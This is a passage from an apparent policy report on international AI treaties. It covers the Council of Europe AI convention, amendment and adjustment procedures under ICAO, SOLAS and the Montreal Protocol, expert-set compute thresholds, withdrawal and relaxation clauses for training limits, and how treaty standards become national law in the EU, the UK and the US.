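A party also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, even if a private contractor carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that the convention still covers ordinary police work and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. The convention does not define national security interests, so governments have some room to stretch the exclusion.

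The convention excludes most research and development until a system becomes available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights. It would probably cover a developer that tried an unfinished triage tool on real patients. It would not normally cover training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in a developer's own data centre, although several treaty proposals in the section on capability would regulate or prohibit such training.

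Once a system is available, the system and its design should in principle comply with the convention. After release, a government could therefore ask how the system was trained. That may be soon enough for a biased triage tool, which a hospital can switch off, but it is too late for a dangerous model if thousands of people have downloaded it. The text also does not specify whether a model is "available for use" when only the developer's own staff use it.

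### Reports and meetings

After the convention enters into force, the parties' representatives will meet as the Conference of the Parties. The Conference has no fixed timetable, but the Council of Europe's Secretary General must convene it whenever necessary, and whenever a majority of parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. It must agree on its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of entry into force. It can discuss problems, propose amendments and help settle disputes. It can also recommend how to interpret the convention. These recommendations are not binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith.

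Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private actors. The Conference will decide the format, which could determine whether anyone can compare the parties' grading. If each government must list the systems it treats as high-risk and the duties that follow, the differences will be obvious. A general description of national policy would reveal much less.

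Most supervision would take place within each state. Each party must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Until the Conference exists, a committee of the Council of Europe acts as the convention's custodian, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)*.

### Signed by 21, ratified by one

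On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: the EU, 15 members of the Council of Europe (including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine), Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). News reports up to early December show no later ratification.

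The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the three months would end on 10 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members.

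Some websites wrongly report that it has passed this point. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the starting date and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. None of the three had ratified it by October 2026, and France had not signed separately from the EU.

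China cannot sign the convention, because only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the other states that took part in the negotiations may do so. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite further states to join, but only if every existing party agrees. So at present the convention offers no direct way to set common rules for American and Chinese developers.

States that join must accept almost the whole text. The convention allows only one reservation, which lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its regions. The central government must still apply the convention to itself, but on matters that belong to the regions, it need only inform them and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified with this reservation, it might have to apply the convention to a federal hospital for veterans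 but only encourage a state government to apply it to a county hospital.

### The triage example under the convention

Suppose the convention were in force and the developer, the software firm and the hospital were all in countries that had joined. If the hospital were public, its government would have to apply the convention to the hospital's use of the triage tool, and probably to the software firm's work under its contract with the hospital. The government would need some system for assessing the tool's risks, keeping records and monitoring its effects. If the firm moved the tool to a newer model, new tests would probably be appropriate.

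Patients would also gain some protection. Where a system significantly affects human rights, Article 14 requires a party to make sure that people can get enough information to contest a decision the system "substantially informed" and can complain to an authority. But each party decides what "significantly" and "substantially" mean. A hospital could argue that the nurse made the decision and the tool's ranking was only a suggestion.

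The Council of Europe's explanatory report suggests that people who oversee such systems should have the competence, training and authority to do so. Even with all three, a nurse with forty patients waiting may not have time to question the ranking.

The convention does much less about the model's skill at cyberattacks. An attack that shuts down a hospital can kill patients, so the developer's government could reasonably treat that skill as a risk to human rights and require tests before release. Another government could decide that its criminal law and the developer's voluntary safety framework were enough. It would be difficult to show that the second government had breached the convention, even if the attack hit a hospital in a country with much stricter rules.

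### Different laws under one treaty

Critics can fairly object that parties could satisfy the convention with very different laws. One country might require a clinical trial for every triage tool, while another might rely on its existing patient safety law and published guidance for hospitals. If both had ways to assess risks, hear complaints and oversee compliance, both could plausibly claim to have met their duties. A software firm selling a triage tool in both countries would still face two sets of rules, a problem that international standards are meant to solve.

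The main defence of this flexibility is that it allowed a wide range of parties to sign. A framework convention was one option in a 2020 feasibility study for the Council of Europe. Stoyanova reports that, according to the study, detailed rules might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to be bound by a framework convention. The signatures fit that last prediction, since the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed although they regulate AI in quite different ways. But more than two years after the convention opened, the only signatory to have ratified it was the EU, which already had a detailed AI law. Because the negotiations were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether fixed tiers would have kept any particular state away.

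Stoyanova also argues that the absence of tiers does not necessarily make the obligations weaker. Under the AI Act, a provider can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that its system does only a minor task, and the exceptions are ambiguous. The convention has no high-risk category to avoid. This is a good criticism of the Act's exceptions, but it does not show that the convention protects people better. Under the Act, an authority can check a provider's claim and reject it, but under the convention it can do so only if its own country has passed a suitable rule.

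Courts might gradually make the duties more precise. Stoyanova expects the convention's principles, such as transparency and accountability, to help judges work out what human rights law requires of AI. A judgment by the European Court of Human Rights about a triage tool could influence hospitals across Europe. It would not bind Canada, Japan or the United States, however, and a case can take years to reach the court.

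States could also add stricter rules in later treaties. The convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and an early draft by the Council of Europe mentioned instruments for AI in particular sectors. A protocol on medical AI could set common tests for triage tools, and another could require evaluations of models above a capability threshold. States that preferred to do their own grading could stay out of these protocols.

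## Updating, loosening and ending the standards

A protocol can add rules to a treaty, but states may also need to change the rules already in it. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) thinks a treaty's size or capability threshold may have to be updated periodically as the technology advances. Existing treaties contain several procedures for such changes, which can take anywhere from months to decades.

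### Why ordinary amendment is slow

For an ordinary amendment, the parties negotiate and adopt a text, and each government then seeks approval at home, much as it did for the original treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it, so a treaty can have two sets of rules in force at once.

Even a widely supported amendment can take many years to come into force. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) responded in May 1984 by adopting Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Under Article 94, two thirds of the votes in ICAO's Assembly must approve such an amendment, and at least two thirds of the member states must then ratify it. According to ICAO's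 edition of the convention, Article 3 bis took effect on 1 October 1998, more than 14 years after the vote, and only for the states that had ratified it. Few governments would have defended shooting at airliners, so the delay probably had more to do with crowded parliamentary timetables than with opposition, whereas a new AI threshold would face both.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is harder still to amend, because every party must accept a change before it takes effect.

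### Protocols to a framework convention

Each protocol to a framework convention sets its own conditions for entry into force. The Montreal Protocol, for example, was adopted under a 1985 framework convention on the ozone layer. Its Article 16 required 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals.

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, ask whether this design would suit AI better than separate treaties on separate problems. They worry that without it, the United States and its allies might agree on safety rules that require little of them, while China and countries that felt excluded set up a rival system. Vague shared duties could keep both groups in one treaty until they were ready for protocols. They also appeal to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that regulators can shape a technology most easily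 when it is new, when they know least about its effects. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades.

The obvious risk is that the protocols come late or never. The table uses dates that Villalobos and Maas collected.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | Under four months |
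| Biodiversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol (2003) | 10 years |
| Biodiversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol (2014) | 21 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 years |

Nele Matz-Lück, a legal scholar cited by Villalobos and Maas, argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so they should expect the protocols to be difficult too. The ozone treaties were an exception, perhaps because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could soon sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has only a few developers, but they have no safer substitute to sell, so the timeline of the climate treaties may be the better guide.

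To reduce this risk, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention. It would contain specific duties wherever states already agree, possibly including bans on the most dangerous kinds of system. It would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and set up a basic system for checking compliance that the parties could develop without a protocol. The deadlines are the weakest part, because states may still not agree by then. Specific duties in the convention are a better safeguard, since they apply even if no protocol follows, but they require states to settle more of the hard questions at the start.

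### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The first shipping conventions had such slow amendment procedures that some amendments never took effect. The IMO therefore turned to tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Article VIII of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces, sets out the steps for technical rules:

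1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before discussing it.
2. The Maritime Safety Committee, in which every party may take part, adopts it by two thirds of the parties present and voting. At least a third of all parties must be present.
3. Parties have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if two thirds of those voting choose one.
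4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

An amendment therefore takes at least 18 months (12 + 6) to enter into force after the vote, or 24 months after the IMO circulates the proposal. The IMO's timetable for a mandatory code on autonomous ships allows exactly 18 months between adoption and entry into force.

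A government that objects to a new rule can keep the old one, but the other parties no longer have to accept its ships' certificates on that subject. If it only needs more time, it can instead exempt itself for up to a year, and the others must still accept its certificates. Governments therefore have a good reason to delay rather than refuse outright.

The procedure does not cover changes to the convention's articles or to the first chapter of its annex, which still need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Amendments on ship structure normally apply only to ships built after the amendments take effect. An AI treaty could likewise apply a new test only to models whose training starts after a certain date. Unlike ships, however, models do not wear out, so the exempted ones could stay in use indefinitely.

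### Adjustments to the ozone limits

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) leaves states even less room to stay out of changes. Under Article 2(9), the parties can change the limits on chemicals already on its lists, after an assessment of the science. The secretariat must send them the proposal at least six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice.

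Parties to the Montreal Protocol used this power at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original text, reproduced in *Article 2* on the UN Environment Programme's website, required them to cut consumption of the main CFCs to 80% of its 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The current text requires a cut to 25% from 1994 and to zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and later dates for developing countries. The parties agreed on this faster timetable in Copenhagen in November 1992. As the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains, adjustments bind all parties, and these took effect ten months later.

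Adding a new chemical takes longer. When the parties decided in October 2016 to control HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate, they had to use an ordinary amendment. It entered into force in January 2019, and only for the parties that had ratified it.

An AI treaty could copy this distinction. Parties might raise a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP by adjustment, but they would have to ratify a new kind of trigger, such as compute used at run time. The votes might be harder to win than those on ozone, where the science supported lower limits. Some governments want a higher AI threshold and some authors want a much lower one, and parties that lost the vote would have to comply or leave the treaty.

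### Aviation standards and the right to differ

Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, two thirds of ICAO's 36-member Council can adopt a safety standard, so 24 of ICAO's 193 member states are enough. A majority of all member states can then reject it, but ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that this has not happened in more than 70 years. A proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption, according to ICAO's description of the process. The Council normally votes in March, the standard becomes effective about four months later, and states should apply it from November.

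Article 38 lets a state that finds a standard impractical keep its own rule if it notifies ICAO of the difference. These notifications are meant to give a reliable record of what each state does, but the Council reported in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* (2013) that audits had found them "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed to report had no effective process for identifying differences, and 52% of audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. In some cases, ICAO took an average of 22 months after an amendment applied to publish the differences.

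If governments don't report differences in their standards, the hospital in the triage example might assume that a foreign developer had tested its model to the latest common standard when the developer's government had kept an older one.

The Council blamed part of the problem on frequent amendments, and its draft resolution would have limited each annex to one amendment a year. The United States points out in its paper *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation* that once ICAO has published the date from which a standard applies, even changing that date requires another amendment. If an AI body updated its tests every few months, many governments would probably fall behind, however quickly the body could vote.

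### How far AI can move in 18 months

At METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. They found that it doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. If that rate continues, the time horizon after m months will have grown by a factor of

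2^(m / 3.6).

At this rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double five times, a 32-fold increase, in the 18 months that a SOLAS amendment takes to come into effect. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers, so by then the figure would be 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

| Procedure | From vote to effect | Growth in time horizon |
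|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 6 months at least | 3 times |
| ICAO standard | About 8 months | 5 times |
| SOLAS amendment, shortest period | 18 months | 32 times |
| SOLAS amendment, default period | 30 months | About 320 times |

The growth rate seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A doubling time 10% longer would lower the factor of 32 to about 23, and one 10% shorter would raise it to about 47. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

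It is less clear how far the trend applies outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

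*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart gave time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google found. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so these figures put models working inside OpenAI about 18 months behind the extrapolated trend. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

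Even if the trend held everywhere, models would not be 32 times as dangerous after 18 months, and a threshold would not be 32 times out of date. Breaking into a badly defended hospital network may take a skilled person a day, so a model could do it without a time horizon of five months. How badly a threshold ages depends on what it measures. A threshold that applies to any model able to break into a certain practice network keeps its meaning, although more models will cross it and the safeguards it requires may be too weak for the most capable ones. A compute threshold gradually becomes a less accurate measure of ability, for the reasons in the section on capability. METR's figure does not measure how quickly this happens, because time horizons also grow when developers use more compute.

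The example shows that states cannot wait to see the next generation of models before they start amending a rule. They would have to write rules that allow for models that do not exist yet, or let somebody change the details faster than any procedure in the table permits.

### Letting experts change the numbers

Governments make the decision in all of these procedures, but a treaty could instead let a body of experts change a threshold. People who test models would probably be the first to notice that a threshold was missing dangerous models, and they could act within weeks. Baker notes that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took more than ten years to negotiate and that states will probably not have that long with AI. If negotiation is that slow, it makes sense for the treaty to establish who may change the thresholds so that states don't have to renegotiate them each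 time.

The main objection to letting experts update the limits is that countries haven't consented to the new ones. Suppose a parliament ratifies a treaty that regulates models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and two years later the experts lower the limit to 10²⁵. Companies in that country now have duties that its parliament never voted on. The parliament did agree to the procedure, just as it lets a national regulator set limits on pollutants. But it can take back the regulator's power by passing a law, whereas it cannot rewrite a treaty alone. Agreeing to a procedure is also very weak consent if the procedure could produce almost any rule.

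Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains why governments might object to a council asked to estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe. The council might worry more about AI escaping human control, while a government worried more about mass unemployment. The council might also be more or less cautious than the governments that appointed it. Governments would see this as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to join. Narrower questions, such as whether a model can pass a specified test, would leave the council fewer political judgements to make.

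A treaty can also limit the experts' power to update the standards. For example, it might let them change only the compute threshold, by at most a factor of ten a year and within the range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Parliaments would then know before ratifying how strict the threshold could become. The compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year, by a factor of 3 on the lowest estimate and 60 on the highest. A threshold that can change by a factor of ten a year would keep up with the lowest estimate but not the highest.

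The EU has already delegated power in this way. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can itself change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the member states' governments three months to object, which they can extend by another three, and either can revoke the Commission's power. These checks answer most of the objection about consent. But although the procedure is quick, the Commission has not changed the threshold since the Act became law in 2024.

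Opt-outs protect consent more directly, because no state has to follow a rule it rejects. The harm they can do depends on the kind of rule. If a country opts out of a new test for triage tools, the people at risk are mostly its own patients. If it opts out of a new threshold for cyberattack capability, its developers can release models that endanger hospitals everywhere, and the countries most likely to opt out are those with developers to protect. Use-based rules could therefore allow most opt-outs, while rules on dangerous capabilities would need something closer to the binding adjustments of the Montreal Protocol.

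A sunset clause, which makes a rule expire on a set date, offers a compromise. The experts' change could take effect at once but lapse after 18 months unless the parties confirmed it. This works better for tightening a limit than for loosening it, because developers can resume training when a stricter limit lapses, but models trained under a looser limit still exist after it lapses. A treaty could let experts tighten limits provisionally and require a vote of the parties to loosen them. Developers would have good reason to complain, since they would lose time and money whenever the experts tightened a limit unnecessarily.

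### When a limit should loosen

Some treaty proposals would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute, and the parties would need to know when the prohibition might end. Finke examines when a limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose could be relaxed. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have joined, that some country outside the treaty could still develop frontier AI, and that parties comply mainly to protect their reputations. A "relaxation condition" is whatever must happen before the limit rises.

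Finke surveyed eight earlier treaties, mostly on nuclear weapons, other arms and the environment, and found none with criteria for deciding that it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set rules for states that want to leave early. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a term of 15 years, which could be extended five years at a time, and either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other states still dispute whether this was valid.

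Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Finke ranks accuracy first, meaning how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. The others, in order, are how much sovereignty the condition leaves to each state, how easily everyone can verify that it has been met, and whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
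|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A limit could end on a fixed date, which is easy to check but unrelated to the danger, and developers could spend the last year preparing for a burst of training. It could instead end after a period without incidents, but that would be weak evidence of safety because the most dangerous systems would not exist yet. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

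Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, is the most accurate condition for loosening a limit, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which testers spent 3,000 hours on a safeguard against misuse without finding a method that defeated it on all ten harmful requests. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that loosened its limit once the safeguard passed the first test would have done so too early.

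Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions for relaxing the limit, because nobody can yet write good ones. The limit would apply from the start, and the agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties themselves would have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

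This design protects consent because no expert body can impose its answer, but it favors any party that wants the limit to lapse. That party can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limit to expire. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of parties might be enough, which would remove the veto from some states but not from the most powerful ones. A stronger safeguard would be to make the extension automatic unless most parties voted against it.

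A compute limit left unchanged for five years would also loosen in effect. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 3 every year, a developer at the limit after five years could train a model that would have needed 3⁵ = 243 times as much compute at the start. Without research restrictions like those Scher and colleagues propose, the parties might have to lower the limit repeatedly to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

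### Leaving on four months' notice

Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously well behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The parties would need to be free of the limit before that country could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the parties bound while the outsider trained its model.

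Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. It is slightly longer than the three months required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke's survey wrongly lists that treaty's notice period as six months.

The length of the notice period for withdrawal depends on how quickly companies can build data centres and on whether the parties can detect new ones before they are finished. If the parties could track chips reliably, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

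A party could also abuse the clause, a risk this scenario leaves out. It could invent an emergency, build its data centres during the four months and start training on the first day it was free. The other parties would have only those four months to persuade it to stay or prepare to leave themselves. A longer notice period would protect them better against a party acting in bad faith, but it would leave every party more exposed to countries outside the treaty. The choice therefore depends on which threat the drafters fear more.

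Leaving out an exit clause would restrict withdrawal but not rule it out. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party could still leave if all the others agreed, if the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. A party could also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee and that radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider were close to overtaking the parties. But parties to a treaty limiting AI would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen rapid progress in AI.

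## Turning international standards into national law

A treaty body might tighten a threshold within six months, but no developer has to obey the new figure until it is part of some country's law. Transposition is the process by which a state gives an international rule effect in its own law. It differs between countries, and it can make a rule less precise or add exceptions.

### Four routes

In some countries, courts can apply a treaty directly. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that can bind everyone become binding once the government has published them, and they override conflicting statutes. Direct application is quick, but it works only for rules that a judge can apply as they stand. A Dutch court could enforce a ban on employers using emotion recognition on their staff, but it could do little with a provision requiring each party to "ensure" that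 developers test dangerous models, because that duty falls on governments and the provision doesn't specify who must test what.

In other countries, such as the UK, a treaty creates no duties for companies until the legislature passes an implementing statute, as Parliament did for chemical weapons in 1996. Legislators can copy the treaty's wording or change its substance. The 1998 US statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention added two exceptions that are not in the convention. It lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

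A parliament can also pass a general statute and let a minister or agency set the details by regulation. The government can then update them without another parliamentary vote, which is useful for numbers that quickly become outdated. South Korea's AI Framework Act, for example, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree.

Finally, a law can refer to a standard that someone else maintains. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes this as the way voluntary technical standards can become binding. The law's effect then depends heavily on whether it refers to the current version of the standard or a fixed one.

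Since 2015, British ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that refer to an international instrument including any later amendments, so an IMO amendment can become British law without further action. Federal agencies in the United States may refer only to a particular edition, and a later revision has no effect until the agency approves it.

If a treaty body replaces its test for cyberattack skill with a harder one, developers in a country whose law refers to the current version must use the harder test as soon as it takes effect. Developers in a country whose law refers to the old version can keep using the easier test, and the country may be in breach of the treaty although its government has done nothing new. But a reference to the current version lets an outside body change national law, so the objection about consent in the previous section applies here. A legislature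 could limit the problem by accepting automatic changes to test methods but voting on changes to the threshold.

References to outside standards can also make the law expensive to read, because ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, charge for most of their standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that standards with legal effects under EU law are part of that law, and that the public interest required the Commission to release the toy standards at issue.

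### Regulations and directives in the EU

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive binds each state to a result but lets it choose the form and methods, so the state has to write the rules into its own law. This step is called transposition, and strictly speaking, directives are the only EU acts that require it.

The AI Act is a regulation, so the software firm in the triage example would face the same high-risk rules in Portugal and Poland. National governments still have to appoint authorities and set some penalties. The hospital's duty to protect its network comes mainly from NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that member states had to write into national law by October 2024. The following month, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for not reporting that they had fully done so.

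An agreement that the EU itself joins binds both its institutions and its member states, but the EU would normally still legislate to create duties for companies. If it used a regulation to implement an AI treaty, developers would face the same text in every member state. A directive would let states fit the treaty into their existing laws, but it would lead to 27 versions and probably some long delays.

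### How a technical standard gains legal force

The AI Act says what a high-risk system must achieve, but gives little engineering detail. Much of that detail is meant to come from harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how they acquire legal force:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard on a particular subject.
2. A committee of experts drafts it, with Commission officials observing.
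3. The organisations publish the finished standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the law.
5. If it passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

After the last step, a company that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. An authority that thinks the triage tool breaks those requirements then has to prove it. The software firm may comply in some other way, but it has to show that its own method meets the requirements. The standard therefore remains legally voluntary, although most firms will have a strong reason to follow it.

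The Commission adopted its request for standards in May 2023, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's own scientists. The request covered ten subjects, from data quality to human oversight, and experts soon fell behind because they struggled to agree on the scope of the work. The first standard, on how providers should manage quality, came out in July 2026, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) from CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists it as applying as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. The first of the requested standards therefore took more than three years to gain legal effect, about twice as long as the fastest SOLAS amendment takes after a vote.

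CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which was still a draft standard in May 2026, states on its cover page that members must give a finished European standard the status of a national standard "without any alteration". Those members include the standards bodies of the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. A British firm can therefore follow the same text as a German one, but doing so creates no presumption of conformity under British law.

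This method has two weaknesses for a treaty that grades AI by capability as well as by use. The Commission's request covered high-risk systems but not the duties on general-purpose models. Developers of those models can use a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, but the code does not shift the burden of proof. The software firm will therefore have a clear legal way to show that its triage tool complies before the developer has an equivalent for the model it runs on.

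The other weakness is the experts' limited authority. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that, unlike other product safety laws, the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Engineers are well placed to specify how a firm should measure the tool's errors for older and younger patients, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference between the two groups is acceptable.

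### The trade rule that favours international standards

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (1995) requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations on products. Members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or national security. A regulation that follows the international standard for such an objective is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

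The EU lost a case under this rule in 2002. It had allowed companies to sell only one species of fish as preserved sardines, while an international food standard also allowed other species if the label named, for example, their place of origin. Peru complained, and it won because the EU had not used the standard as a basis for its regulation.

If an AI treaty's technical annex counted as an international standard, a party that copied the annex into national law would have some protection against trade complaints, and WTO members outside the treaty would have a reason to copy it too. But in a 2012 dispute over labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the organisation behind an international standard must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. A test agreed by a closed group of allies would probably not qualify.

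The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers only goods, so it would apply to a scanner that contains AI but probably not to a model that customers use over the internet, which looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services has a much weaker provision on international standards. The WTO's Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can often block the ruling by appealing.

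### Two meanings of risk

The European Commission asked for a new standard instead of using ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI introduced in the first section. It found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management that the AI Act requires. The Commission made this choice even though the trade rule appeared to favour ISO/IEC 42001, it prefers to build on international standards, and European organisations can adopt them whole.

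The first problem is that ISO and the EU AI Act define "risk" differently. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) compares the two definitions. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. ISO's definition concerns an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people.

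The triage tool shows how the two can lead to different decisions. In the section on the Council of Europe convention, a hospital calculated that two urgent patients a year would wait too long because of the tool. Suppose the software firm's only objective is profit, and it sees a 5% chance each year of paying €2 million in compensation, an expected loss of 0.05 × €2 million = €100,000 a year. If fixing the fault costs €400,000 a year, the firm can leave it alone and still claim to have managed the risk to its objectives. Under the AI Act, it would have to consider the danger to the two patients whether or not anybody sued.

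Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can make patient safety one of its objectives. The standard also requires the company to assess a system's impact where the potential effects on people are high, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). But it regulates how an organisation runs its processes, so an auditor could certify a company with thorough procedures and a poor triage tool. The standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to contracts, circumstances or law.

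Nannini and colleagues argue that adding a few European clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 would not close the gap, because the two approaches address risks to different parties. They consider ISO/IEC 42005, a newer international standard on impact assessments, closer to the EU's aims, but leave open whether it could partly close the gap.

If another country challenged the EU's choice at the WTO, the EU's best defence would be that a standard about an organisation's objectives may be inappropriate for protecting patients. For the same reason, if treaty drafters made certification under ISO/IEC 42001 their common rule, a European firm could satisfy the treaty and still break the AI Act. They would do better to define the harm in the treaty and cite the ISO standard only for management procedures.

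### The United States

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 senators out of 100 can block one. In 2012 a convention on the rights of people with disabilities fell five votes short, at 61 to 38. Even with the Senate's consent, a treaty binds domestic courts only if it is "self-executing" or Congress has implemented it, as the Supreme Court held in 2008. A treaty that required governments to make developers test their models would almost certainly need a statute as well.

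Presidents have other ways to conclude an agreement. Congress can approve one by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for the WTO agreements in 1994. A president can also join an agreement alone if existing law gives the government enough power to carry it out, as Barack Obama did with a 2013 convention on mercury pollution. Agreements that a president joins alone are easy to leave. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

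Applying standards to frontier AI is difficult under existing legal powers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework under which developers may volunteer unreleased models for review. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Even without that clause, the president would have needed an existing or new statute to create a licensing system, according to an analysis in Just Security.

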